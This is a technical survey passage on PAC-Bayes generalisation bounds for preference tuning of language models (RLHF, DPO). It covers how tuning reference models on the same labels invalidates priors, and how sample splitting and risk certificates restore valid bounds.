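1. They trained a teacher by reinforcement learning, starting from Qwen3.5-4B, a model with about 4 billion parameters. The teacher used a common low-rank method of fine-tuning (LoRA) with no special effort to keep the update small.
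2. They trained a student to imitate the teacher. For each weight matrix that the update changes, the student trains only 16 numbers, which scale fixed random matrices.
3. They rounded the student's trained numbers to five possible levels.

The experiments covered mathematics, programming, general knowledge and translating questions into database queries. The students kept 84–97% of the teachers' accuracy, and their updates were on average 14,796 times more compressible. At δ = 0.05, the guaranteed accuracies exceeded the base model's measured accuracy by 9–51% and were within 6–11% of the students' measured accuracy. Without the teacher, the guarantee was 15% lower on average, and with ordinary LoRA on the 4B model it was vacuous.

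These guarantees hold for new prompts from the same distribution as the training prompts. Zhu and colleagues have not shown that such strong compression is possible for much larger models. The guarantees also require the base model to be independent of the training prompts. The general-knowledge dataset includes MMLU, a collection of exam questions that has been public for years. If the base model were pretrained on such questions, it would be data-dependent, and the bound would not cover it.

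### A stability analysis without a prior

Li, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Theoretical Understanding to the Generalization of RLHF*, use algorithmic stability instead of a prior over weights. If replacing one training prompt barely changes the trained policy's objective on any prompt, performance on the training prompts must be close to performance on new ones. They assume that the true reward is a linear function of known features, that the developer can observe it, and that the policy is π_ref reweighted by the exponential of such a linear function. If the features of the n training prompts cover the feature space increasingly well as n grows, the gap in performance between training prompts and new ones shrinks roughly as 1/√n.

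Their setting is much easier than RLHF in practice. The policy class contains the exact optimum, so the same parameters maximise true reward minus the KL penalty for every prompt. With enough prompts and full coverage of the features, Li and colleagues show that training recovers these parameters exactly, with high probability. The setting has no noisy comparisons to overfit, so the analysis doesn't address errors in a learned reward model. Tang and colleagues describe the linear reward and the exact KL penalty as restrictions that their own analysis removes. In their analyses, both groups treat π_ref as fixed and don't consider where it came from.

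### The logging policy as prior

Many deployed systems, such as recommendation services, record which action they took, with what probability, and how the user responded. *Bayesian Counterfactual Risk Minimization* (London and Sandler, 2018) studies how to train a better policy from such logs. For a language model, the closest match is a chat service that logs users' ratings of single responses. In London and Sandler's analysis, a hypothesis is a rule that assigns an action to every context, and a stochastic policy is a distribution over rules. They estimate a new policy's reward by weighting each logged reward by π(a|x)/max(p, τ), where π(a|x) is the new policy's probability of taking the logged action a in context x, p is the logged probability of that action, and τ is a floor that limits how large the weights can get.

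They observe that, although the prior must not depend on the training data, "the prior can generate the data". Independence here means that the prior would stay the same if someone collected the data again, so the data may depend on the prior in any way. Since the logging policy exists before the first user responds, a prior built from it meets the condition, even though the policy determined every action in the logs.

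London and Sandler choose a Gaussian prior centred on the logging policy's weights μ₀, with standard deviation σ₀, and a Gaussian posterior centred on μ with a standard deviation σ no larger than σ₀. With d weights,

KL(Q||P) ≤ ‖μ − μ₀‖²/(2σ₀²) + (d/2)·ln(σ₀²/σ²).

This suggests penalising the squared distance from μ₀ instead of the usual squared distance from zero. They tested this on two image datasets. They trained a logging policy on 1,000 labelled images, used it to guess labels for the remaining images, and recorded a reward of 1 for each correct guess. The new penalty worked better than the usual one whenever the logging policy was better than random guessing. The experiment meets the independence condition because the 1,000 images were not in the logs.

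Flynn and colleagues describe bounds that hold even when the policy that collects the data changes in response to earlier data, as happens when a developer alternates between collecting ratings and tuning the model on them. The prior must still predate all the data in the bound, so a tuned model is a valid prior only for data collected after the tuning.

When the logging policy is unknown, London and Sandler estimate it from the logged actions, ignoring the rewards. They centre the prior on the average of this estimate over all possible logs. Like the oracle prior, this prior depends only on the data distribution. The bound contains the distance to the estimate rather than to its average, plus a correction that shrinks as 1/√n.

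These bounds are hard to apply to whole responses. With 20,000 logged examples, a KL(Q||P) of 10 nats, δ = 0.05, a probability floor of τ = 0.1 and an estimated risk of 0.5, London and Sandler's bound on the true risk is 0.99, where 1 is the worst possible. A response of a hundred tokens typically has a probability far below 0.1 under any model, so with this floor the estimated reward would be close to zero for every policy. A lower floor makes the bound vacuous. Aouali (2026) works on reducing the variance of such estimates in *On-Policy and Off-Policy Learning for Large Action Spaces*, also with a PAC-Bayes analysis. RLHF avoids importance weights by using a learned reward model, but is then subject to that model's errors.

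*PAC-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Trains Generalizable Policies* (Zitouni, Hennequin and colleagues, 2026) gives a bound for agents that act over many steps, in which one policy collects the data and a distribution over the weights of another policy serves as the prior. So the model that generated the data can be the prior, but it doesn't have to be.

### The training penalty is not the KL term of a bound

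The penalty in RLHF is the divergence between two distributions over responses, averaged over prompts, while KL(Q||P) is the divergence between two distributions over weights or rules. Applying the same operation to draws from two distributions can never increase their KL divergence (the data-processing inequality). So if applying rules drawn from P and Q to prompts produces the responses of π_ref and π, the divergence between responses to any prompt is at most KL(Q||P). The response divergence does not give an upper bound on KL(Q||P) in return. London and Sandler give a similar result for softmax policies, in which the distance between two sets of weights limits the divergence between their outputs.

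KL(Q||P) can be large even when the divergence between responses is small. For example, swapping two hidden units in a neural network, together with their connections, leaves every response unchanged but can move the weights a long way. The bound is then looser than it needs to be, even though the model is no worse.

The dangerous case is memorisation. Suppose each of the 20,000 prompts in the running example has two equally good responses, and raters prefer one or the other at random. A rule drawn from the prior picks between the two at random, independently for each prompt. The trained model has memorised the raters' choices, so it always picks the preferred response on these prompts but does no better than chance on new ones. Its divergence from the reference model is ln 2, or 0.69 nats, on each training prompt, so the average in a training log would also be 0.69. With β = 0.1, the penalty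 is only 0.07 on a reward scale of 0 to 1.

Over all the prompts, however, the trained model has fixed 20,000 coin flips, so KL(Q||P) is at least 20,000 × ln 2, or 13,863 nats. Maurer's bound then limits the model's error rate on new prompts to just over 50%, which is almost exactly right. If the developer had used the average of 0.69 nats instead, the simplified version of the bound would have limited the error rate to 1.5%.

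The response-level inequality still holds in this example, but the developer can't use it to detect that the proxy reward is too high. If r̂ has also memorised the raters' choices, it scores the preferred response 1 and the other 0, although both have a true reward of 0.5. The trained model's proxy reward on these prompts is then 1, twice its true reward. The log-moment accounts for this gap, but nobody can compute it without knowing r*.

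A bound can also be tight without any penalty on the responses. Zhu and colleagues trained their teachers with no KL penalty, and their guarantees depend only on the student's measured accuracy, the number of prompts and the number of bits in the student's update.

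## Reference models tuned on the same human preferences

If a developer tunes the reference model on the same comparisons used to fit r̂, the reference model becomes a data-dependent prior. The inequality that limits how far r̂ overstates r* still holds, but the developer can no longer assume that the errors of r̂ average to zero on the reference model's responses. Several published training methods reuse the comparisons this way, either because no better reference model was available or because a tuned one gave better results.

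### How the overlap arises

In the standard version of DPO, the reference model exists before the preference labels. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes a pipeline in which the reference model writes two responses to each prompt, people choose between them, and DPO trains on their choices. But developers often want to use public preference data with responses from some other model. One of the paper's datasets, from the AI company Anthropic, has 170,000 dialogues, each ending with two responses from an unknown language model and a label for the one that a person preferred. Rafailov and colleagues had no matching fine-tuned model to use as a reference, so they trained Pythia-2.8B, an open model with 2.8 billion parameters, on the preferred responses alone, to bring it closer to the model that had written the responses. They then used the result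 as the reference model for DPO on the same dataset.

Training on the preferred responses uses the labels, because they determine which responses the model trains on. Suppose a prompt has two equally good responses, a base model gives each a probability of 50%, and the rater picks one at random. If fine-tuning raises the chosen response to 80%, its odds are 4 to 1. If DPO on the same pair multiplies those odds by 4, the chosen response reaches 94%. The training log would show a KL divergence of 0.08 nats from the fine-tuned reference model, but the divergence from the base model is 0.47 nats.

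Pan, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-DPO*, reuse the labels on purpose. They first train a supervised fine-tuned model (the SFT model) on a preference dataset, using DPO or a similar method that needs no reference model (SimPO). They then go back to the SFT model and run DPO on the same dataset, with the result of the first run as the reference. Their reason is that the reference model controls how much DPO learns from each pair. The gradient of the DPO loss on a pair is proportional to

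λ = σ(β ln(π_ref(chosen|x)/π_ref(rejected|x)) − β ln(π(chosen|x)/π(rejected|x))).

If the policy starts as a copy of the reference model, λ starts at 0.5 for every pair. A reference model that has already trained on the pairs gives more weight to those it learned to order correctly. For example, with β = 0.05 and a policy that assigns both responses equal probability, λ is 0.73 if the reference model favours the chosen response by 20 nats, and 0.27 if it favours the rejected one by 20 nats. Pan and colleagues want DPO to concentrate on pairs that the model can learn, but pairs whose labels the reference model only memorised also get more weight.

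The reference model can also change during training without any step reusing the labels that its reference was trained on. *sDPO* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2024) divides the preference data into chunks and runs DPO once per chunk. Each step uses the previous step's model as both its starting point and its reference. The first chunk was about 12,000 pairs from OpenOrca, and the second was about 60,000 pairs from UltraFeedback, a public dataset whose labels come from GPT-4 scores. The reference model for the second step had trained on OpenOrca but not on UltraFeedback, so it could serve as the prior in a bound computed on the UltraFeedback pairs, but not in one computed on both chunks.

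Even in the second step, the reference model depended slightly on the UltraFeedback labels. Kim and colleagues put the easier dataset first, judging difficulty by how often the SFT model agreed with the labels. Since there are only two possible orders, adding ln 2 (about 0.7 nats) to the KL term accounts for this choice.

Kim and colleagues also measured what happens when a reference model trains on the pairs it will later be used with. For each UltraFeedback pair, they computed ln(π_ref(chosen|x)/π_ref(rejected|x)). The average was −38.60 for the SFT model and −25.10 after training on OpenOrca, but 84.35 after training on UltraFeedback itself. They think this jump likely reflects overfitting, and warn that developers who adopt an open model as a reference could have the same problem without knowing it, because it is often unclear what such a model trained on. Determining how much of the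 change is memorisation would require the same average on UltraFeedback pairs that the model had not trained on.

A company that keeps collecting comparisons faces the choice of reference model in every round. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, simulated four such rounds. In each round, the latest policy wrote pairs of responses and a reward model with 7 billion parameters, standing in for human raters, labelled them. Wolf and colleagues then trained a much smaller reward model on the labels and a policy on its scores. They varied three things:

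- whether the small reward model trained on the latest comparisons only, on a sample from all rounds, or on everything collected so far;
- whether the policy trained on the scores of the newest small reward model, on the mean or minimum of the scores from all of them so far, or on the scores of a single model with their averaged weights;
- whether the policy restarted from the SFT model in each round, continued from the previous round's policy, or started from a mixture of the two.

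If the policy restarts from the SFT model, the reference model was trained before any labels were collected. If the policy continues from the previous round while the reward model trains on comparisons from all rounds, the reference model and r̂ both depend on the same labels.

Restarting from the SFT model and using all the comparisons worked best. Continuing from the last policy with a sample from all rounds worked worst, and the average reward from the large model stayed at or below zero in the third and fourth rounds. Wolf and colleagues attribute this to early overoptimisation that later rounds could not undo, and to a loss of variety in the policy's responses. They changed the policy's starting point and its reference model together, so we cannot tell how much damage came from reusing labels.

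### Prompts, responses and labels

A comparison consists of a prompt, two responses and a label, and a reference model may have trained on any of these. Reusing labels violates the condition on the prior, because the labels contain the raters' noise.

Reusing prompts or responses does less harm. Suppose the reference model trained on the 20,000 prompts of the running example, or on all 40,000 responses, but the developer did not use the labels to choose what it trained on. If we hold the prompts and responses fixed, the reference model is fixed too, and the proof of the bound works with the labels as the only random part of the data, provided they are independent of one another. The bound then limits the error rate that fresh raters would find on the same 20,000 pairs, but not the error rate on new prompts, because the reference model may suit the prompts it trained on better than others.

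The reference model may write the responses, since the data may depend on the prior. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) calls pairs "on-policy" if the model in training or a recent checkpoint of it wrote the responses. It describes a common compromise in which developers generate a batch of such pairs before DPO starts or resumes and mix them with older datasets. If the checkpoint that wrote the batch is also the reference model, it is a valid prior for the labels in the new batch, but not for any older dataset it has already trained on.

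The best-documented overlap in a recent open recipe is in the prompts. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) describes the two stages in which the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) trained its OLMo 2 1B model. The supervised fine-tuning (SFT) stage used 866,138 examples, and the DPO stage used 378,301 preference pairs, which Ai2 built from its own SFT model's responses. None of the preference data carries a safety label, yet some pairs reuse safety prompts from the supervised stage. These shared prompts would not invalidate a bound on the same pairs with fresh labels. But if the preferred response to a shared prompt were also the example response from the supervised stage, the label would have influenced the reference model. Ruling this out would require comparing the responses as well as the prompts.

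Many other recipes use different datasets for the two stages. In *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape* (2026), the supervised stage used about 1.9 million examples from one Ai2 dataset, and the DPO stage used 258,622 pairs from another, with 1,300 more held out for validation. Some runs kept the same SFT model but used 60,000 UltraFeedback pairs for DPO instead. Using separate datasets makes it less likely that a label influences both stages, but prompts can still overlap, as in the OLMo recipe.

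Labels can also affect the reference without any extra training. *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-Based Preference Optimization* (Yuan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) addresses pairs where the reference model favours the rejected response. DPO gives less weight to such a pair once the policy favours the rejected response less strongly than the reference model does. With β = 1, suppose the reference model favours the rejected response by 3 nats and the policy favours it by 1 nat. The weight λ is then 0.12, compared with 0.73 if the reference model were neutral. Yuan and colleagues therefore treat the reference model as neutral whenever it favours the rejected response. They report an average relative improvement of 41.2% over DPO.

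Their rule depends on the label, because the label determines which response counts as rejected. If the rater had chosen the other response, the reference model would have kept its influence on the pair. So no single model fixed before the labels serves as the reference, and a bound has to use the KL divergence from the original reference model instead.

### What studies of reference choice measured

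Liu, Liu and Cohan (2024), in *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization*, tested whether DPO works better with a stronger reference model. They ran DPO on UltraFeedback, starting from two SFT models with about 7 billion parameters each. They scored the results on AlpacaEval 2, which has 804 instructions and uses a GPT-4 model to compare each response with one written by GPT-4. Scores are win rates in percent, adjusted because the judge favours long responses. The two stronger reference models score 20.55 (Mistral) and 34.40 (Llama 3) by themselves.

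| SFT model | Before DPO | DPO with itself as reference | DPO with Mistral 7B Instruct v0.2 | DPO with Llama 3 70B Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 7.57 | 16.25 | 20.25 | 15.37 |
| Tulu 2 7B | 8.50 | 10.46 | 7.85 | 11.17 |

A stronger reference model helped only when it came from the same family as the model in training. Tulu 2 7B, a fine-tuned Llama 2 model, did worse after DPO with the Mistral reference than it had before DPO. The best β was 1.0 with the stronger reference models that helped, and 0.01 or 0.02 when a model was its own reference.

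Liu and colleagues also reused the labels, much as Pan and colleagues later did. They took the best Mistral model from ordinary DPO, which scored 16.24, and used it as the reference for a new DPO run that started from the SFT model and used the same data. Of the five values of β, one gave 16.75 and the other four gave between 14.80 and 15.20. Only the best β improved on ordinary DPO, by about half a point, and it was identified by its score on the benchmark itself.

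Pan and colleagues report larger gains in *Pre-DPO*, averaging 2.5 points on the AlpacaEval 2 benchmark and 2.6 points on Arena-Hard. The extra training does not explain these gains. A 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model that was already instruction-tuned scored 35.2 after a second pass of ordinary DPO and 39.3 with the tuned reference model.

They also separated the effect of a tuned reference model from the effect of reusing labels. They split UltraFeedback at random into halves A and B, tuned one reference model on each half, and then trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on each half with each reference. The AlpacaEval 2 scores were:

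| DPO on | Reference: SFT model | Reference tuned on the same half | Reference tuned on the other half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half A | 11.6 | 13.9 | 12.9 |
| Half B | 13.9 | 14.1 | 13.8 |

Pan and colleagues conclude that a reference model guides training better on data it was tuned on, but the evidence for this is weak. The advantage of using the same half is 1.0 point on A and 0.3 on B, while ordinary DPO differs by 2.3 points between two random halves of one dataset. With about 800 test instructions, a win rate of 13% has a standard error of around 1.2 points if we count each comparison as a win or loss. Reusing the labels may therefore help little compared with tuning the reference model on other data, which would make it a valid prior.

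Kim and colleagues used a different measure, the average score on four question-answering benchmarks. DPO scored 74.31 when run in steps and 72.67 when run on all the data at once. Most of the difference came from one benchmark, TruthfulQA. When they divided the data into chunks at random instead of putting the easier dataset first, the score fell to 72.56, so the order of the data may matter more than updating the reference model.

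A reference model can also be a valid prior but a poor one. *Why Alignment Must Precede Distillation* (Cha and Cho, 2025) studies distilled reference models, which are small models trained to imitate larger ones. Distillation tends to preserve common responses and lose rare ones. If a good response has almost no probability under the reference model, the KL penalty for producing it is very large, and DPO learns almost nothing from pairs in which it is the preferred response. Cha and Cho found that models aligned after distillation earned substantially lower reward than models aligned before it. Distillation does not violate independence, since it need not involve any preference labels.

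These benchmark scores measure how good a model's responses are, not whether a bound holds, and they can go up while the training error becomes a worse guide to the true error. UltraFeedback's labels come from GPT-4, and the judge in AlpacaEval 2 is also a GPT-4 model, so a gain on that benchmark may partly reflect errors that the labels and the judge share.

A direct test would compare the error rates on training pairs and held-out pairs. Liu and colleagues report held-out accuracy for their best Mistral model, whose score β ln(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) ordered 75% of held-out UltraFeedback pairs correctly.

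### A Gaussian example

A reference model can be much better than its predecessor and still make a bound fail, as a simple example shows. Let π₀ be a model that predates the comparisons, and let the proxy reward be r̂ = r* + e, where e is its error. Suppose that on responses from π₀, r* and e are independent and normal with mean zero and variances 0.16 and 0.04, respectively, so r̂ has variance 0.20.

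The developer now tunes the reference model on r̂ with an inverse temperature of 5:

π_ref(y|x) = π₀(y|x)·exp(r̂(x, y)/0.2) / Z(x).

This is the exact solution of the RLHF objective with β = 0.2. Reweighting a normal distribution by exp(5r̂) leaves all variances unchanged and raises the mean of each quantity by 5 times its covariance with r̂. These covariances are 0.20 for r̂, 0.16 for r* and 0.04 for e. So under the reference model, the average proxy reward has risen by 1.0, the average true reward by 0.8 and the average error by 0.2.

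The response-level inequality gives a limit on this error. Under π₀, the log-moment of the error is 0.02λ², so for any policy π,

E_π[e] ≤ (KL(π||π₀) + 0.02λ²) / λ.

With the best λ, the right side is 0.2·√(2·KL(π||π₀)). The KL divergence of the reference model from π₀ is 5² × 0.20/2, or 2.5 nats, so the bound is 0.2·√5, or about 0.45. The actual error is 0.2, so the bound holds.

Suppose the developer measures KL from π_ref instead and keeps the same log-moment. The reference model's divergence from itself is zero, so the formula allows no error, although r̂ overstates the true reward by 0.2. By continuity, the formula also fails for policies that are close enough to the reference model.

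The formula fails because the errors no longer average zero on the reference model's responses. Their mean there is 0.2, so the correct log-moment is 0.2λ + 0.02λ², and the correct limit is

E_π[e] ≤ 0.2 + 0.2·√(2·KL(π||π_ref)).

This version is valid, and it is exact at the reference model. But the developer would need to know the 0.2, which can't be inferred from r̂. Estimating it would require fresh labels on the reference model's responses.

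Tuning the reference model on a different set of comparisons would have been harmless. Suppose the developer had used a score r* + e′, where e′ has the same variance as e but is independent of both e and r*. The true reward would still have risen by 0.8, and the average of e under the reference model would have been zero.

The valid limit of 0.45 is more than twice the actual error because it has to cover every policy within 2.5 nats of π₀. The worst of these reweights π₀ by the error alone, and its average error is exactly 0.45. The valid bound therefore guarantees that the reference model gains at least 0.55 in true reward, while its actual gain is 0.8 and its proxy gain is 1.0. The reference model would clearly beat π₀ on a benchmark that measured r*, but the bound that measures KL from the reference model would still be wrong.

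### Charging KL from an earlier checkpoint

The example suggests measuring the KL term from the last checkpoint that did not depend on the comparisons, whatever reference model the developer used in training. Write P for the distribution based on that checkpoint, P′ for the one based on the tuned reference model, and Q for the posterior. Then

KL(Q||P) = KL(Q||P′) + E_Q[ln(dP′/dP)].

Here dP′/dP is the ratio of the two probabilities or densities. The identity follows from splitting the log-ratio into two terms, as in the argument for the oracle prior. A developer who has logged the divergence from the tuned reference model only needs to add the second term.

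For distributions over responses, the developer can estimate this term by sampling responses from the trained policy and averaging ln π_ref(y|x) − ln π₀(y|x). This requires the weights of the earlier checkpoint but no further labels. In the Gaussian example, ln(π_ref/π₀) is 5r̂ − 2.5. Under the reference model, r̂ averages 1.0, so the term is 2.5 nats, which the shortcut left out.

The correction is an average under Q, so it generally differs from KL(P′||P). It can be negative if training moves the policy back towards the earlier checkpoint. A policy that returned to π₀ would have a KL of 2.5 nats from the reference model and a correction of −2.5, for a total of zero.

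For Gaussian distributions over weights, with the same standard deviation σ in every direction, the correction is

(‖w − w₀‖² − ‖w − w′‖²) / (2σ²),

where w, w₀ and w′ are the weights of the trained model, the earlier checkpoint and the tuned reference model.

In the running example, the trained model was 2,000 nats from a prior fixed before the 20,000 comparisons. Suppose the developer first tunes a reference model on all 20,000 comparisons, and the final model ends up an illustrative 200 nats from it. Using only 200 nats in the bound would give a gap of √(208.6/40,000), or 0.07, and a model that misorders 25% of the comparisons would appear to have a true error rate of at most 32%. If the final model is still 2,000 nats from the earlier checkpoint, the correction adds 1,800 nats, which gives a valid gap of 0.22 and a limit of 47% on the error rate.

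With several rounds of training, adding up the divergences from each round can understate the total. Suppose each of four rounds moves the weights by 20σ, a divergence of 200 nats. If the moves are all at right angles to each other, the total divergence is 800 nats, which equals the sum over the rounds. If they are all in the same direction, the weights end up 80σ from the start and the total is 3,200 nats. The developer should therefore compare the final model directly with the earliest checkpoint. Wolf and colleagues observed such compounding in model responses, where policies that continued from the previous round started each new round further from the SFT model.

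Which checkpoint is early enough depends on the comparisons that enter the bound. For Kim and colleagues' second step, the model trained only on OpenOrca is early enough if the bound uses only UltraFeedback pairs. For *Pre-DPO*, the SFT model is early enough if its supervised training did not use the preference labels. For Rafailov and colleagues' dialogue model, the right checkpoint is Pythia-2.8B before they trained it on the preferred responses. Even the base model is too late if its pretraining text included the labels, as with the exam questions in Zhu and colleagues' bound.

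Even when the developer can identify an earlier checkpoint, measuring KL from it does not remove errors that a fresh set of labels would repeat, and the valid bound can be too loose to use. In Wolf and colleagues' experiments, pooling the comparisons helped most at divergences of 50 to 200 nats from the SFT model. With the error variance of the Gaussian example, the bound at those divergences would be 2 to 4, five to ten times the standard deviation of the true reward.

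Measuring KL from the SFT model does not make the bound any tighter than it would have been without the tuned reference model, but it lets the developer choose the training penalty and the bound separately. A developer could train with the tuned reference model, as Pan and colleagues do, keep any improvement it brings, and still compute a valid bound by measuring KL from the SFT model.

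## Sample splitting: one part of the data for the prior, the rest for the bound

Measuring the KL term from a checkpoint that predates the preference labels gives a valid but usually loose bound. Sample splitting also keeps the bound valid, with less loss of tightness. The developer tunes the reference model on some of the comparisons, centres the prior on it, and computes the bound on the rest.

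### The split bound

Suppose there are N comparisons. The developer sets aside m of them, the held-out part S₁, and uses only the rest, S₀, to build a prior P₀. *Conditionally Gaussian PAC-Bayes* gives the resulting form of Maurer's bound. If m is at least 8, then with probability at least 1 − δ every posterior Q satisfies

kl(L̂₁(Q) || L(Q)) ≤ (KL(Q||P₀) + ln(2√m/δ)) / m,

where L̂₁(Q) is the empirical risk of Q on S₁ alone. Given S₀, the prior is fixed, so the argument for a prior trained on last year's comparisons applies unchanged.

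In both the logarithm and the denominator, m counts only the held-out comparisons. The posterior may use all N comparisons, because the bound holds for every Q at once. The developer can therefore tune a reference model on S₀ and then train the final model on S₀ and S₁ together.

In the running example, suppose the developer tunes a reference model on 10,000 of the 20,000 comparisons and trains the final model on all of them, and that the final model's KL divergence from the reference model is 300 nats. The gap between true and empirical risk is then at most √(308.3/20,000), or 0.12. If the final model misorders 25% of the 10,000 comparisons held out from the reference model, its true error rate is at most 37%. The limit was 47% when the earlier checkpoint was the reference model, with a KL divergence of 2,000 nats and all 20,000 comparisons in the bound.

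Halving m doubles the weight of each nat of KL in the bound. The split therefore gives a tighter bound only if the tuned reference model cuts the KL by slightly more than half, here from 2,000 to below 996 nats.

Flynn and colleagues believe that Matthias Seeger was the first to split the data in this way, and they name Catoni, Ambroladze and Germain among those who followed. Rivasplata and colleagues describe the priors in *Tighter PAC-Bayes Bounds* (Ambroladze, Parrado-Hernández and Shawe-Taylor, 2007) and in a 2012 paper by Parrado-Hernández and others as trained on a separate portion of the data. *Recursive PAC-Bayes* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reports that Ambroladze and co-authors had already seen that using part of the sample to train the prior does not always help. They also saw that a prior that does not depend on the data can do better when the whole sample is used to compute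 the bound.

Flynn and colleagues also state the split bound for policies trained from logs. An importance-weighted estimate of the reward replaces the empirical risk, and the developer may use any method to learn the prior from the first part of the logs.

### When a prior built from data beats the oracle prior

The oracle prior, the average of the posteriors over all possible datasets, is the best prior that ignores the sample. Dziugaite and colleagues asked whether a prior that uses part of the sample can do better, even though this leaves fewer examples for the bound.

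For a given S₀, the best prior is the average posterior over all datasets that contain S₀. Its average KL is the conditional mutual information I(S₁; h | S₀), which measures how much the choice of predictor h still depends on the held-out examples once we know S₀. Dziugaite and colleagues compare the two priors in the form of the bound that has a constant b and no square root. The prior built from S₀ gives a bound at least as tight on average if and only if

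I(S; h)/N − I(S₁; h | S₀)/m ≥ 2(1 − b)·B + ln(1/δ)·(1/m − 1/N).

B is the average amount by which the posterior's empirical risk on S₁ exceeds its empirical risk on the whole sample. It is zero if the developer picks the held-out examples at random. The last term is the penalty for having fewer examples, and is only 0.00015 when N = 20,000, m = 10,000 and δ = 0.05.

The outcome therefore depends mostly on the left side, which compares the information per example in the whole sample with the information per example in the held-out part. If examples are independent and the learning rule ignores their order, the left side is never positive, because knowing some of the other examples never reduces the information an example carries about the rule's output. A data-dependent prior can beat the oracle prior only if S₀ contains examples with an outsized influence on the result.

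Dziugaite and colleagues constructed a toy problem with this property. Each input has some coordinates that reveal its label and many more that are pure noise. Training a linear classifier takes one pass through 100 examples, and step t adds the input, multiplied by its label and a step size of 1/t, to the weights. The first example therefore counts 100 times as much as the last. The posterior adds Gaussian noise to the final weights.

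Noise in the data causes large random variation in the weights, and the first 24 examples account for 98% of the variance it contributes. A prior that ignores the sample cannot account for this variation, so even the oracle prior gives a vacuous bound, averaging above 1. A prior that uses the first 24 examples gives an average bound of about 0.15, computed on the other 76.

Neural networks show a milder version of the same effect. Developers usually train them by stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which updates the weights on a small batch of examples at a time, and the final weights depend heavily on the first few updates. Dziugaite and colleagues therefore started two training runs on the same first batches. One run then continued on all the data to produce the final weights, while the other continued on S₀ alone to produce the centre of the prior.

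They tested the method on MNIST, a dataset with 60,000 training images of handwritten digits, and obtained a bound of about 11% on the error rate. The best published bound they compare it with was 46%, which Zhou and others obtained in 2019 by compressing trained networks. Dziugaite and Roy's lower figures from 2017 were for networks trained to minimise the bound itself. In the new experiments, the bound was looser for networks trained to a lower training error, probably because the extra training changed the weights in ways that could not be predicted from S₀.

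Dziugaite and colleagues also trained networks to minimise a split bound directly. Their best result on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, was an error rate of about 20% with a bound of about 23%. Ordinary training of the same network gave about 16% error.

The running example probably lacks such influential examples, if the training procedure shuffles the comparisons and treats them alike. We supposed earlier that the oracle centre brings the average KL to 500 nats, which gives a gap of 0.113 on all 20,000 comparisons. Without influential examples, and with half the comparisons in S₀, no centre can bring the average KL below 250 nats, so the gap is at least 0.114. The split therefore cannot beat the oracle prior here, and the 300 nats assumed above is close to the best case. But nobody has the oracle prior, and the split's gap of 0.12 is still much better than 0.22.

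### Certificates for neural networks

In *Tighter Risk Certificates for Neural Networks*, Pérez-Ortiz, Rivasplata and colleagues (2020) obtained much tighter bounds by learning the prior from half of the MNIST training images. They trained a network on those images by ordinary methods and centred a Gaussian prior on its weights. Starting from this prior, they trained the posterior on all 60,000 images to minimise a PAC-Bayes bound. They then computed the certificate, the final bound on the error rate, using only the 30,000 images that had not been used to learn the prior. For comparison, they also centred priors on random initial weights.

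| Network | Centre of the prior | Certificate | Test error of the posterior | Test error at the prior's centre |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | Random weights | 31.6% | 9.2% | 87.9% |
| Fully connected | Trained on half the data | 2.8% | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| Convolutional | Random weights | 21.7% | 5.1% | 94.8% |
| Convolutional | Trained on half the data | 1.55% | 1.04% | 1.04% |

Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues found that the prior overfits easily, so they trained it with dropout, which randomly switches off units during training. They chose settings such as the prior's width by trying many combinations and keeping the one with the best certificate. Strictly, this selection requires a union bound, but they note that even 42 million combinations would add only about ln(42,000,000)/30,000, or 0.0006, to the right side of the bound.

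They hope such methods will lead to what they call self-certified learning, in which a developer trains on all the data and gets a guarantee without a test set. In more than 600 training runs on a tenth of the MNIST data, networks with lower certificates tended to have lower test errors, so a developer could use the certificates to choose between models.

### The comparison with a held-out test

In the last two columns of the table, the posterior with a trained prior is no more accurate than the network at the prior's centre, so nearly all the learning took place before the bound applied. *PAC-Bayes Compression Bounds So Tight That They Can Explain Generalization* (2022) proposes comparing the PAC-Bayes bound with a simpler one, obtained by applying Hoeffding's inequality to the held-out error of the single network at the prior's centre, with no KL term. If the PAC-Bayes bound is not much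 stronger, it only confirms that the prior already had a low error. According to the paper, existing data-dependent bounds are strong almost entirely because of the prior.

The convolutional network at the prior's centre misclassified 1.04% of the 10,000 MNIST test images. The usual bound for a single fixed network therefore limits its true error rate to 1.34%, with a failure probability of 0.025. The certificate for the posterior was higher, at 1.55%.

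The running example fails the check too. Suppose the predictors score a response by how much more probable they make it than the earlier checkpoint does, so that the reference model has an error rate of its own. If the reference model misorders 30% of the 10,000 held-out comparisons, Hoeffding's inequality bounds its true error rate at 31%. The final model misorders 25%, but the split bound guarantees only that its true error rate is at most 37%. The split bound would give the stronger guarantee only if the final model misordered at most about 20%.

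Dziugaite and colleagues reply that the two methods serve different purposes. A held-out test requires data that the final model has not trained on, and it can show only that the model generalises. In a split bound, the posterior depends on the whole sample, and the KL term measures how far the data held out from the prior moved it. A small KL therefore helps explain why the model generalises, because it means the training procedure would have produced nearly the same model from other data. They agree that someone who only wants the tightest guarantee should train on most of the data and test on the rest.

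This answers the objection only for training done after the prior is fixed. If the posterior barely moves from the prior, as in the experiments of Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues, the bound doesn't explain why the prior was good.

A developer who just wants to know a preference model's error rate should usually prefer a test. Keeping 1,000 comparisons out of training altogether uses only 5% of the training data and gives a margin of 0.039, about a third of the split bound's 0.12. The split bound's one practical advantage is that it would still hold for the last model if the developer tested model after model on the same 1,000 comparisons and used each result to design the next. Hoeffding's inequality would no longer be reliable in that case.

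### Recursive PAC-Bayes

Splitting also throws away information about the prior. A prior tuned on 100 comparisons and one tuned on 10,000 enter the bound in the same way, and the bound doesn't depend on how well either did on the data used to tune it. Wu and colleagues point out that updating the prior in several stages is therefore pointless, since the only sample size in the final bound is that of the last batch.

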